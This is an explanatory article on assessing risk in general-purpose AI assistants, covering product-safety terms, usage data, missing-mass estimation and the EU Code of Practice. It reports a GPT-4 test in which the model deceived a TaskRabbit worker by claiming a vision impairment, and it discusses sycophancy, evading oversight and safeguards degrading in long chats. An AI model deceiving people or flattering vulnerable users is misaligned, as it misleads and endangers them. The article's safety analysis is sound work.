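# Risk assessment for general-purpose conversational AI whose uses cannot be listed in advance

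## How risk assessment works for a product with one purpose

Risk assessment means working out how a product could hurt someone, how badly and how often, and deciding whether that is tolerable. Manufacturers of lifts, kettles and heart monitors do this before they sell anything, starting with what the product is for. Since late 2022, a few companies have had to do it for a different kind of product, conversational AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. These assistants accept almost any request in ordinary language, and people bring them homework, recipes, tax letters, computer code and marital troubles. The people who assess them take much of their vocabulary from product safety, as does the European Union's AI Act.

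### The vocabulary

*Safety aspects* (2014), which engineers know as Guide 51, gives the basic definitions. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published it for the committees that write safety standards. ISO's *Medical devices* (2019), better known as ISO 14971, applies nearly the same terms to medical equipment and software and adds a fuller procedure. ISO confirmed that edition in March 2025.

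Harm is injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and a hazardous situation is a circumstance that exposes someone to a hazard. The boiling water in a kettle is a hazard. A toddler who can reach the cord is in a hazardous situation, and the harm would be a scald.

Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. ISO/IEC break the probability down into people's exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of an event that can cause harm, and the chance of avoiding or limiting the damage. A kettle maker can work on any of these factors. For example, a shorter cord makes an accident less likely, and a locking lid limits the spill.

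A product's intended purpose is the use the provider states for it. ISO treats "intended use" and "intended purpose" as the same thing and looks for it in the manufacturer's specifications, instructions and other information. For a medical device, the statement typically covers the medical condition, the patients, the kind of user, the setting and how the device works. If a product comes without such information, Guide 51 takes its intended use to be whatever people generally understand the product to be for. The intended purpose also has legal consequences, but in a risk assessment the assessor uses it to decide where to start looking for hazards.

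People also use products in ways the supplier did not intend. When such a use results from "readily predictable human behaviour", both standards class it as reasonably foreseeable misuse, and the manufacturer has to plan for it. One example is standing on a kitchen chair to change a light bulb. Misuse covers accidents and honest mistakes as well as deliberate acts, and the predictable behaviour includes that of children, elderly people and people with disabilities.

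Residual risk is the risk that remains after the manufacturer has put safeguards in place, and there is always some. Guide 51 therefore defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, where what is tolerable depends on the current values of society. A product that is safe in this sense still has hazards. Other bodies use some of these words differently, so the UK's product safety regulator, OPSS, keeps a glossary, the *Risk Lexicon*, to tell its staff which meaning applies.

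### The sequence

The two standards differ in detail, but a manufacturer who follows either goes through roughly these steps:

1. State the purpose of the product and identify its likely users, including those who are more easily hurt because of age, illness or poor literacy.
2. List the uses that follow from the purpose, and the misuses that ordinary behaviour makes likely.
3. Find the hazards in each use and misuse, from installation through to disposal.
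4. Estimate the probability and severity of each harm.
5. Reduce any risk that is too high, then estimate it again.
6. Judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

This is a use-by-use assessment: the list from step 2 supplies the material for everything after it.

Risk estimates are often rough. *AI and Product Safety Standards Under the EU AI Act* (Pouget and Zuhdi, 2024) gives a typical pair of scales. Severity runs from negligible (temporary discomfort at most) through moderate (a minor injury that needs treatment) to significant (serious injury, permanent impairment or death). Likelihood runs from unlikely through possible (a few times in the life of the system) to very likely, though some manufacturers use numerical probabilities instead. The assessor places each risk in a grid of severity against likelihood, and a written policy determines which cells are tolerable. ISO/IEC point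 out that few or no past accidents need not mean a low risk.

The manufacturer follows a fixed order of preference when reducing risks. It first tries to design the hazard out, as Pouget and Zuhdi illustrate with surgical instruments that have rounded edges. Where design cannot do enough, the manufacturer adds guards and protective devices, such as a cover over a blade or a password on a patient record. Warnings and instructions come last, and may supplement the stronger measures but not replace them. The order is based on experience that a property of the product itself tends to keep working, whereas guards fail or people bypass them, and users may not follow instructions.

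The manufacturer should write the rule for the final judgement, called an acceptance criterion, before seeing the result. ISO requires medical device makers to set objective criteria but does not prescribe any level of acceptable risk, so two careful manufacturers can set different levels. Device makers must also judge the overall residual risk of the device, and the criterion for this may differ from the one for individual risks. A risk that remains after all reasonable measures may still be acceptable if the benefits outweigh it. After the product goes on sale, the manufacturer keeps collecting information about it and reopens the assessment if a new hazard appears or an old estimate proves too low.

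### A chatbot that only books medical appointments

Suppose a medical practice wants a chatbot on its website that only handles appointments. Its purpose fits in one sentence: adult patients of the practice use the chatbot to book, move or cancel routine appointments with a doctor or nurse there. Many of these patients are ill or old, and some read the chatbot's language poorly.

The list of uses has three entries. The misuses take more thought, but the receptionists could name most of them in an hour. Patients will describe their symptoms, and they will ask for medical advice because the system belongs to their doctor. Occasionally someone will try to find out about another person's appointment.

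The practice might turn that list into the following record, using the scales above to rate each risk before any safeguards are in place.

| Hazardous situation | Harm | Severity | Likelihood | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A patient with chest pain books a slot nine days away | Late treatment of an emergency | Significant | Possible | A detector for urgent symptoms stops the booking, shows the emergency number and alerts reception |
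| The chatbot misreads a date that the patient typed | Missed appointment, delayed care | Moderate | Very likely | Patients choose from a calendar of free slots and cannot type a date |
| A patient asks whether to stop a medicine before a blood test, and the chatbot generates a wrong answer | Injury from a missed dose | Significant | Possible | The chatbot can send only replies that staff wrote in advance, and it passes medical questions to a nurse |
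| A stranger enters a patient's name and birth date | Disclosure of a visit to the mental health nurse | No level fits | Possible | The chatbot shows a booking only after the user enters a code from the patient's own phone |

The calendar and the prewritten replies are design measures because they prevent the chatbot from misreading a typed date or making up medical advice. The symptom detector and the phone code are guards, and either can fail. The website should also have a notice reading "In an emergency, do not use this page", but a frightened patient may not read it.

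The last row is blank because the severity scale describes injuries, and the stranger has injured nobody. Product safety developed around physical harm. Pouget and Zuhdi explain that the AI Act extends risk assessment to fundamental rights such as privacy and non-discrimination, for which assessors have much less guidance on judging severity. The practice would have to write its own severity level.

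Invented numbers can illustrate the residual risk for the patient with chest pain. Suppose the chatbot handles 20,000 conversations a year, and the patient has urgent symptoms in one of every 500, or 40 conversations. If one in 40 of these patients takes the distant slot and waits, the practice should expect one dangerous delay a year. A detector that catches nine in ten urgent messages would miss four of the 40, reducing the expected number of delays to 0.1 a year, or one every ten years. The severity stays the same, because an untreated heart attack is as dangerous as before.

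Whether one delay in ten years is acceptable depends on the criterion. The practice could, for instance, require that the chatbot cause no more delays than the telephone line does, since Guide 51 allows comparison with similar products. It would also have to assess the risks that the detector itself creates. If every mention of pain sets it off, people with sore knees will call the emergency number, and ISO/IEC warn against reducing one risk with a measure that creates another, intolerable one.

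### The assistant

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Its users type into the same empty text box whether they want to ask about knee pain, summarise a contract or get a bedtime story.

A conversational AI runs on a large language model, which *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) describes as a mathematical function that takes in a string of words and returns a probability for every word that could come next. Developers first train the model to predict the next word across a very large amount of text, then train it further to give good answers and avoid certain harmful ones.

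The assistant is the product people use. It consists of a model, the standing instructions the company sends with every request, tools such as web search and image generation, and the app. ChatGPT has kept its name while running on GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o, o1, o3 and GPT-5, and OpenAI has also adjusted the models and their instructions between those releases. An assessor therefore has to record which model and version of the assistant a finding concerns.

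A provider develops an assistant or its model and offers it to others, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, Anthropic with Claude and Google with Gemini. A deployer uses a provider's model or assistant in its own setting. If the medical practice had built its booking chatbot on one of OpenAI's models, OpenAI would be the provider of the model and the practice would be the deployer. *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (Fry, 2025) describes the EU's AI Act as aimed primarily at providers, with deployers of high-risk systems helping to monitor them in use and reporting serious incidents.

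At the end of July 2025, ChatGPT had more than 700 million weekly users, close to a tenth of the world's adults, and Chatterji and colleagues counted 18 billion messages a week. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026). More than half of ChatGPT's active users write mainly in a language other than English, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026).

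To find out what these people wanted, Chatterji and colleagues used software to sort about 1.1 million messages from consumer accounts into 24 categories, which they then combined into seven topics. The five topics below covered most of the messages.

| Topic | Examples | Share in July 2024 | Share a year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance | How-to advice, tutoring, health and fitness | about 29% | about 29% |
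| Writing | Editing, emails, translation, fiction | 36% | 24% |
| Seeking information | Facts, products, recipes | 14% | 24% |
| Multimedia | Creating or analysing images | 2% | just over 7% |
| Technical help | Programming, calculation, data analysis | 12% | about 5% |

The share of messages that looked work-related fell from 47% in June 2024 to 27% a year later, although the number of such messages more than tripled.

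Smaller categories still contain many messages. Relationships and personal reflection made up 1.9% of the messages in the sample. Consumer accounts sent ChatGPT about 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, so if that share held, about 50 million a day concerned relationships or personal reflection. Requests for tutoring or teaching, at about a tenth of all messages, would come to more than 260 million a day.

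Later figures come from OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), which cover individual accounts up to September 2026. The series starts from slightly different values than the 2025 paper, so figures should be compared only within the same source. Practical advice is now the largest category, at 28.1% of requests, while writing has fallen from 34% to 21% since July 2024 (Rijo, *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, 2026). About one message in five is a request for information (Southern, *ChatGPT Data*, 2026). Multimedia had reached 7.8% by the second quarter of 2026, and OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) links the rise to a new image generator released in April. The work-related share fell from 51.6% to 32.2% (Rijo, *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot*, 2026).

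OpenAI's *ChatGPT's expanding world of work* (2026) divides consumers' work requests alone into 165 kinds of activity, from preparing teaching materials to analysing business data. In a sample of accounts opened between October 2025 and May 2026, OpenAI also found that six months after signing up, people had tried twice as many kinds of task as in their first 28 days.

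## Why a list of uses is never complete for a general assistant

The receptionists at the medical practice could name most uses and misuses of a booking chatbot in an hour, but OpenAI could not do the same for ChatGPT in a year. There are several reasons for this, some more convincing than others.

### The product comes before the purpose

Product safety rules assume that people design a product to serve an existing purpose. Boine and Rolnick (2023), in *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act*, found this assumption throughout the early drafts of the EU's law. They compare an AI model with geotextile, a permeable fabric that builders lay in the ground for strength or drainage. Manufacturers follow one European standard when they sell the fabric for roads and another when they sell it for dams. They can adapt to either standard because they know what the fabric is for.

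The provider of a general-purpose model trains it before anyone knows who will use it or for what. Whether such a model has an intended purpose in law is disputed. Boine and Rolnick argue that the provider cannot tailor its data and methods to each application, because the model is meant to do many tasks and has too many possible uses. Some of these uses surprise even the provider. For example, researchers got a language model to reproduce the scores of COMPAS, software that predicts whether a US defendant will reoffend, although nobody had built the model for that.

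The number of uses alone would not stop a large provider from assessing each one. The finest classification that Chatterji and colleagues applied to ChatGPT messages has 333 categories, based on a US government list of work activities. If an assessor also distinguished three levels of user vulnerability, three lengths of conversation and ten settings, such as a home, a school and a hospital, there would be 29,970 combinations. Spending an hour on each would take one person about 15 years, or 30 people six months. The harder problem is that conversations within a single combination would still carry quite different hazards.

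The assessor also cannot safely shorten the work by considering only high-stakes uses. The drafts that Boine and Rolnick studied did roughly this by listing sensitive purposes such as recruitment, credit scoring and border control. But people have also been harmed by uses that were not on the list. ChatGPT falsely accused a US radio host of embezzlement, and lawyers who used it to help write their briefs cited cases that did not exist.

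### One answer, different people

For an assistant, the severity and likelihood of a harm can depend more on the user than on the use.

Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *Safe for Whom?*, tested this with questions about health and personal finance, based on Reddit posts and worded so that anyone could ask them. The models GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered the questions. Professionals from healthcare and financial advising wrote profiles of imaginary clients with low, medium or high vulnerability. A highly vulnerable client had several problems at once, such as heavy debt, a chronic illness and nobody to turn to. Another model, OpenAI's o3, then rated the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, once for a generic user and once for a client whose profile it was given.

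The answers scored about 5, or "safe", for the generic user. For a highly vulnerable client, the same answers scored about 3, or "somewhat unsafe", across all three models and both subjects. For clients with low vulnerability, the score stayed at 5 or rose to 6. A single safety rating for "advice on debt" would therefore be too low for some users and much too high for others.

The exact size of the drop is not very reliable, because the clients were imaginary, the judge was an AI, and the researchers did not check its ratings against those of human experts on a large scale. Still, the drop appeared in all six combinations of model and subject, and a doctor would expect it, since advice to skip breakfast and lose weight may suit a healthy office worker but endanger someone who takes insulin. *CASTLE* (2026), a benchmark for AI in education, illustrates the same problem with two students who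 send an identical question. A kind, harmless-looking reply calms one student but could contribute to the other's death if that student is already at high risk.

A kettle maker can protect toddlers by fitting every kettle with a shorter cord. For an assistant, there is often no single piece of advice that suits every user, and it may be unable to tell which kind of user it is talking to.

Kempermann and colleagues also tested whether users could close the gap by supplying the missing facts themselves. They added one, three or five facts about the client to each question. One selection came from 100 regular chatbot users per theme, who ranked what they would be likely to mention, and the other from ten professionals per theme, who ranked what mattered most for safe advice. Neither selection fully closed the gap. Even a user who volunteers the five facts a professional would pick can still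 get an answer that is less safe than it looks.

Questions of this kind are common. Anthropic analysed a million conversations with Claude and found that people sought personal advice in about 6% of them, according to the University of Michigan's *People are asking AI models for life advice*. Health and wellness made up 27% of that group and personal finance 11%, which together is about 23,000 conversations.

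### Uses change after release

A list can also go out of date. Chatterji and colleagues grouped ChatGPT's users by when they signed up and found that messages per user had increased in every group. They attributed this to better models and to users "slowly discovering new uses for existing capabilities". The shift away from work came mostly from existing users changing their habits. In newer data, OpenAI reports that people sent 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than they had at the start.

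Use changes quickly when new features arrive. Multimedia messages, for example, rose after new image generators came out, and OpenAI found that they now make up more than one message in ten in Brazil and Colombia. The population of users also changes. OpenAI found that in France and Czechia, the share of messages sent by people aged 35 or older was more than ten percentage points higher in mid-2026 than a year earlier.

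These figures are good evidence that the mix of uses changes, which is enough to make an estimate of likelihood unreliable. They are weaker evidence that new kinds of use appear, because OpenAI measured the breadth of people's use with 53 fixed categories, and a new kind of use could not show up as an additional category. When someone tries translation for the first time, the use is new to them, but an assessor's list would already include it. If change were the only difficulty, a provider could update its list every few months, much as device makers reopen their assessments after sale.

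### Rare uses involve many people

Every assessor leaves out some uses because they are too unlikely to matter. The medical practice, with 20,000 conversations a year, would see a one-in-a-million use about once in 50 years, but a provider that handles a billion conversations would see it about a thousand times.

At scale, an assessor can no longer stop listing uses on the usual assumption that any missing ones will hardly ever happen, even though scale doesn't make any use harder to think of. Whether a thousand conversations involving a missing use matter depends on what goes wrong in them. An assessor could tolerate a thousand bad limericks but not a thousand wrong doses of a child's medicine.

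### One conversation can have several uses

A conversation can change from one use to another, which a list of uses doesn't capture. Suppose a student asks for help with an essay on *Hamlet*. An hour later she writes that she will miss the deadline, then that she will lose her scholarship, and then that she sees no point in going on. The conversation has changed from tutoring to an emergency, though no single message clearly marks the change. An assessor who had carefully analysed tutoring would have looked for wrong facts and cheating, and might not have considered a student in crisis.

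Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* page reports that longer counselling or coaching conversations with Claude "occasionally morph" into companionship. Axios' *How Claude became an emotional support bot* (2025) reports that these users had not come for companionship. "Occasionally" doesn't specify how often this happens, and companionship is not a crisis, but the finding shows that a user's opening request is an unreliable guide to what follows.

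Safeguards can also weaken as a conversation gets longer. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as an exchange grows. The company explained that ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when a user first mentions intent, but many messages later give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented. Ars Technica quoted this statement in *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is “helping people when they need it most”*, an article about a lawsuit over the death of teenager Adam Raine. The lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT brought up suicide 1,275 times in their conversations, six times as often as he did. In *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026), OpenAI announced updates to help ChatGPT notice danger that builds up gradually.

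Conversations can drift from one use to another, which is a stronger objection to use-by-use assessment than the number of uses, because a longer list does not solve it. An assessor could list both "tutoring" and "suicidal crisis", with good safeguards for each, and still miss the hazard that arises when a conversation moves from one to the other.

### Estimating what the list leaves out

Once an assistant is in use, a provider can estimate how much its list is missing. *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023) traces the method to Alan Turing and I. J. Good, who worked on it at Bletchley Park in the 1940s. Biologists now use it to estimate how many genetic variants they have yet to find. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) describes a similar problem with Shakespeare's vocabulary. Efron and Thisted treated his works as a sample and estimated that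 he knew at least 35,000 words that he never used in them. The book warns that people easily mistake a catalogue of what has been observed for a complete one.

Suppose the provider draws a random sample of N conversations and sorts them by type of use. Some types turn up thousands of times and others only once. Call the number of types that turn up exactly once n₁. The Good–Turing estimate is then:

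**share of conversations that belong to types not yet seen ≈ n₁ / N**

To see why, we can remove each conversation from the sample in turn and treat it as the next to arrive. Its type would be new to the provider only if no other conversation in the sample had the same type. That is true of exactly n₁ of the N conversations, so the provider would have seen a new type at a rate of n₁/N.

If a type makes up a share p of all conversations, the chance of seeing it exactly once in N draws is Np(1 − p)^(N−1). Dividing by N leaves p(1 − p)^(N−1). The chance that the type is absent from the sample and then appears in the next conversation is p(1 − p)^N, which is almost identical when p is small. Summing over all types shows that the number of types seen exactly once, divided by N, estimates the chance that the next conversation is of a type not in the sample.

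Suppose a provider sorts 1,000,000 conversations by type and finds 2,000 types that occur only once. The estimated share of later conversations that belong to types not found in the first million is 2,000 / 1,000,000, or 0.2%. That would be about 2 million of the next billion conversations.

*Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that the estimate's expected squared error is at most about 0.617/N, no matter how the types are distributed. For a million conversations, the typical error is therefore at most 0.08 percentage points, so in the worst case the 2 million could easily be 1.2 or 2.8 million.

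The missing 0.2% must consist of at least hundreds of rare uses. A single use that common would have appeared about 2,000 times in the sample and been noticed. The table shows how easily a sample of a million misses a use, depending on how rare it is.

| Share of all conversations | Chance that the sample misses it | Conversations in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | about 0.005% | 10,000 |
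| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 37% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000,000 | about 90% | 100 |

Most unseen uses are presumably harmless. *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2011) gives a version of the estimate that counts only the types of interest, which for an assessor would be the seriously hazardous ones. If 30 of the 2,000 one-off types were hazardous, then about 0.003% of future conversations would belong to hazardous types not yet seen, or 30,000 in a billion. Because this figure is based on only 30 types, its relative error is larger than that of the estimate based on all 2,000.

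The result depends heavily on how the provider divides conversations into types. Chatterji and colleagues used seven broad topics, one of which is "Other/Unknown". Every conversation fits one of these topics and no topic occurs just once, so the estimate is zero. If the provider instead treats every conversation as its own type, n₁ equals N and the estimate is 100%. Neither figure is informative about risk. A sensible division groups conversations that share the same hazards and call for the same safeguards, and the provider should settle on it before counting.

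The method also assumes that conversations are independent draws from a distribution that does not change, which is only approximately true. One user who does the same unusual thing every day can make a type that would have appeared once appear many times, which lowers n₁, so the provider should sample only one conversation per user. The sample must also include the people whose risk is being assessed. Chatterji and colleagues left out users who gave their age as under 18, so an estimate from their data would not cover uses found only among teenagers. Nor can an estimate account for features released after the sample was taken, and before the first release there is no public use to sample.

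### What a list can still do

Lists are still useful, because a provider can name broad categories of use without knowing every use in them. The Berkeley profile, *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025), tells developers of general-purpose models to do this. It builds on the risk framework of NIST, the US standards institute, and asks developers to identify reasonably foreseeable uses, misuses and abuses even where a model has no specific intended purpose. Its examples include disinformation and help with making weapons. It also suggests that developers describe each foreseeable use or type of use.

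A provider should still list the uses it can foresee, even though the list will never be complete. People will certainly ask an assistant about their health, and some will certainly try to write malware with it. The thousands of uses a provider could not foresee do not excuse a failure to prepare for these. But categories broad enough to cover every use are often too broad to reveal the hazard. "Health advice", for example, covers both a question about stretching and a question about stopping lithium, which carry very different risks.

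Piorkowski, Richards and colleagues (2025), in *Developing a Risk Identification Framework for Foundation Model Uses*, make a more ambitious case for starting risk assessment with the use. They point out that a false statement matters when a model summarises search results but may not matter when it brainstorms for a novelist. A model that makes occasional mistakes may be good enough to summarise a film review but not a legal contract. Testing the model alone cannot distinguish between these cases.

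Their framework separates the risks of the model from those of its use, setting, data and instructions, so that an organisation can reuse what it has learned about a model when it puts that model to a new use. They tried the framework on five risks. For one of these, a panel of five AI risk researchers, including an author of the paper, wrote 14 conditions under which the risk might arise, and the team turned the conditions into questionnaires for three stages of a project.

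Piorkowski and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that answers questions at a visitor centre. The project owner describes the problem, the users and the people affected, and states whether visitors can type to the model and see its replies. Because they can, and some may be malicious, the questionnaire flags the risk that a visitor will manipulate the chatbot with carefully worded instructions. A data scientist then checks the model's documentation for signs that the developer screened the training data for abusive language. If the documentation doesn't mention screening, Piorkowski and colleagues would also flag the risk of abusive language. Finally, reviewers decide which of the flagged risks matter at a visitor centre.

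The paper presents a worked design but does not report a trial in a real organisation. It also acknowledges that the "extraordinary number of uses" makes it hard to say which details of a use matter, and it leaves that judgement to people. The method needs someone who can describe the use, such as the project owner at a visitor centre.

### A bank's help desk and an open assistant

The person who can describe how an assistant will be used usually works for the deployer. Barrett and colleagues recommend that each organisation take on the risk tasks it has the information or ability to act on, especially where it has much more of either than others in the supply chain. Tasks specific to a particular setting therefore often fall to the deployer.

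A bank that puts an assistant on its help desk knows from years of call records that customers report lost cards, dispute payments and ask about fees. Its staff also know the likely misuses, such as customers asking which shares to buy or fraudsters pretending to be account holders. Because customers log in, the bank knows their age and perhaps whether they have missed loan payments. Most importantly, the bank can keep its list of uses nearly complete by having the assistant decline everything else. If a customer asks for a wedding speech, the assistant can reply that it only deals with banking, and nobody will think the product is broken.

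The bank can check this with its own transcripts. If it sorts 200,000 conversations by type and finds ten types that occur only once, the Good–Turing method estimates that 0.005% of new conversations will be of a type not yet seen. That is about ten in the next 200,000, few enough that staff could read them all.

Even the bank's list leaves two gaps. A customer who writes about debt may go on to write about suicide, so the bank needs a way to refer customers to a trained person whatever its list contains. The bank also depends on a model it did not build. *Governing General Purpose AI* (Maham and Küspert, 2023) notes that applications often inherit risks from the design of the underlying model. The bank may be unable to find or fix those risks.

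Deploying a general assistant does not by itself enable an organization to list its uses. A university that gives all its students an unrestricted assistant knows who they are, but has little more idea than the provider of what they will ask. It could assess coursework and exam preparation as separate uses, but it would still have to account for anything else students might type.

The provider of an open consumer assistant has almost none of the bank's advantages. Anyone may use the assistant, and the provider often cannot see the circumstances that make an answer dangerous. It can refuse particular requests, but it cannot refuse every use missing from its list, because people choose the product for its range. It should still assess the uses it can name, but it has to look for hazards in the rest from another starting point.

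## Identifying risks without a list of uses

An assessor who cannot list an assistant's uses can start instead from what its model can do, how the model tends to behave, the ways people get hurt, the user's condition, and the choices the provider made in building the assistant. Each starting point leads to hazards that the others tend to miss.

### Five other places to start

A capability is something a model can do if a user gets it to. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), the EU's voluntary rulebook for companies that build such models, lists 14 capabilities that could create large-scale risks, including attacking computer systems, deceiving people, working unsupervised and evading human oversight. Testers can look for these before anyone outside the company has used the model, and a dangerous capability stays dangerous whatever the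 conversation is about. A model that can guide a beginner through making a nerve agent can do so for a chemistry student, a thriller writer or a terrorist. Large models also have capabilities that their developers did not plan, so Barrett and colleagues recommend red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make the model do harm.

Capability tests will not find harms that require little skill from the model. For example, an assistant needs only ordinary fluency to encourage a lonely man to talk to it instead of calling his sister. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, argues that capability assessment alone is not enough to evaluate large-scale risks, and proposes combining capability triggers with benchmarks that measure how safely a model behaves.

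Behaviour is what a model tends to do without being asked. Barrett and colleagues describe a test of GPT-4 before its release in 2023. Evaluators gave the model the goals of gaining power and becoming hard to shut down. They told it to use a worker from TaskRabbit, an odd-jobs site, to solve one of the picture puzzles that websites use to block software. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model answered that it had a vision impairment. The test showed that GPT-4 could deceive someone, and that it would do so without being told to.

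A more everyday tendency is sycophancy, which the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risks, describes as agreeing with users and validating what they think. Sycophancy does little damage when someone wants an opinion on a limerick and a lot when someone has decided to stop taking an antipsychotic. One finding about a model's behaviour can therefore apply to thousands of unlisted uses. But an assessor who knows that a model flatters people still does not know whom the flattery will hurt, and a tendency that testers measure in short exchanges may change in long ones.

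An assessor can start from possible harms and work backwards to how the system could cause them. Barrett and colleagues suggest going through the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and asking how an AI system could affect each right. For the article on privacy, for example, the assessor would ask how someone could use the system for surveillance. This takes only a day or two because the declaration has 30 articles, and the assessor doesn't need to know what users will ask. It works less well for harms that build up slowly. Someone who gradually stops seeing friends has no injury that a doctor would record on any particular day. A list of harms also leaves out their causes, so a tester who sees "suicide" on the list still doesn't know which conversations to try.

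Kempermann and colleagues found that the same answer could be safe for one person and unsafe for another. An assessor can therefore start from conditions that some users are bound to be in, such as being 13, drunk, recently bereaved or convinced that the neighbours are spying on them. All of these occur among hundreds of millions of people, and an assessor can use health statistics to estimate roughly how often before the system is released. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) attributes emotional dependence and delusional spirals to "complex interactions between humans and machines", which a test of the model alone would miss. It also cites a Pew survey in which 64% of American teenagers used chatbots, so a provider can hardly treat young users as unusual. However, assessing only users leaves out people who can be harmed without using the system,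 such as the radio host whom ChatGPT accused of embezzlement.

The remaining starting point is the provider's design decisions. Barrett and colleagues borrow the useful question of what objective the developers gave the system and what perverse behaviour could result from pursuing it. Their example is social media software that learned to maximise engagement by showing people extremist content. Similarly, an assistant trained on users' approval could learn to flatter them. If it has memory, a warm voice and constant availability, the provider has reason to check whether users become attached to it. However, a design review cannot predict how people will respond to these features. The same memory feature can deepen a teenager's attachment and save a patient from repeating a long medical history.

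Emotional reliance shows why an assessor needs several of these approaches. A provider that looked only at dangerous capabilities in 2022 would have had little reason to test for it. Starting from behaviour, the provider might have noticed flattery, and starting from users, it might have thought of isolated people. Starting from design, it might have noticed that the app was available at any hour, for as long as the user wanted. An assessor who considered all three together would at least have had a chance of identifying the risk, although the connection is easier to see in hindsight.

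### The procedure in the EU's Code of Practice

The AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risk, meaning large-scale risk specific to such models. The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's code of practice describes one way to do so. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the code appeared on 10 July 2025, and signing it is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral AI have signed the whole code, and xAI has signed only this chapter. Meta is not listed as a signatory. Companies that do not sign must still comply with the Act and show in some other way that they do.

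The chapter binds only signatories that provide a model at the highest level. The law presumes that a model is at that level if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's duties with fines since 2 August 2026. In a statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs who led the drafting say they assumed that five to 15 providers would fall under the chapter. The bank with a help desk and the medical practice with a booking chatbot have no duties under the chapter.

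A signatory first lists the risks that its model could pose to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Code's examples include major accidents, loss of privacy, damage to democratic processes and harm to public mental health. The signatory must also consider incidents and near misses, what it knows about similar models, and relevant information from the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these providers.

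The company then decides which of the listed risks are systemic. A risk qualifies only if it is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale. The case is stronger if, for example, the risk grows with the number of users or would be hard to reverse. The company also examines whether the risk comes from the model's capabilities, its tendencies, or features such as access to tools. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* describes this as broader than companies' existing practice.

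Four risks go on the list regardless of the result. Appendix 1.4 of the Code specifies them:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of human control over a model
- help with large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers

The company writes scenarios for how each risk on the final list might come about. The Code does not fix their number or length. If the list included public mental health, one scenario might be that a student who uses the assistant for homework every evening starts to believe his teachers are sending him coded messages, and the assistant agrees with him.

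The company then analyses the risk. It gathers information that does not depend on its own model, through literature reviews, incident databases, interviews with experts and consultations with the public, including vulnerable groups. In the student's case, it could ask psychiatrists how delusions usually develop and what makes them worse. The company also tests the model, and some of this testing has to be open-ended to discover unexpected behaviour.

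The company uses the scenarios and test results to model how the harm could happen. The student mentions the messages, the assistant treats them as plausible, he returns the next evening with more evidence, and after some weeks he stops going to school. Breaking the scenario into steps lets the assessor ask how likely each one is and which ones the provider can interrupt.

Finally, the company estimates probability and severity, which it may express in numbers, in a grid like the one the medical practice used, or in a single word such as "moderate". Samwald and colleagues expect the steps to overlap and repeat, and signatories keep gathering information after release. At a meeting in July 2026, the AI Office presented ways to do this with data on actual use, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026).

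A company can carry out the whole procedure without a list of uses, although it has to report its assumptions about how people will use the model. The procedure also makes the company consider the same risk in several ways. However, the decision about which risks count as systemic is important, because the company won't develop scenarios or run tests under the Code for any risk it excludes at that step.

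### Whether the Code covers emotional reliance

Emotional reliance is not one of the four specified risks. The closest is harmful manipulation, which the Code defines as a "strategic distortion" of what people do or believe. But a user can come to prefer the assistant to her friends without being the target of any strategy.

A provider can still include users' attachment to an assistant in its own list of risks, since public mental health is one of the examples given for that list. In its analysis of AI therapy, the Future of Life Institute writes only that systemic risks "may include" risks to public mental health. A provider could object that people also become attached to much simpler chatbots, so the risk is not specific to the most advanced models. But the Code treats a model's persuasive ability and its number of users as sources of systemic risk, and signatories agree to interpret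 the text in light of its purpose. Counting attachment as a systemic risk therefore seems the better reading, because an assistant that converses fluently with hundreds of millions of people can create attachment on a scale that a simple chatbot could not. Still, a provider that read the Code as excluding attachment would not obviously be breaking it.

The chapter applies to models, but memory, voice and notifications belong to the product around the model. Signatories recognise that their assessment should include the surrounding system as far as they can reasonably foresee it, so people may disagree about whether it should have covered features added later.

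Providers may write their procedures with catastrophes in mind. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, published an example of the document signatories use to describe their procedures. METR wrote it from the viewpoint of a hypothetical developer that wants to address "potential catastrophic risks", and does not present it as ideal. A company that copied its scope could easily leave out harm to lonely individuals.

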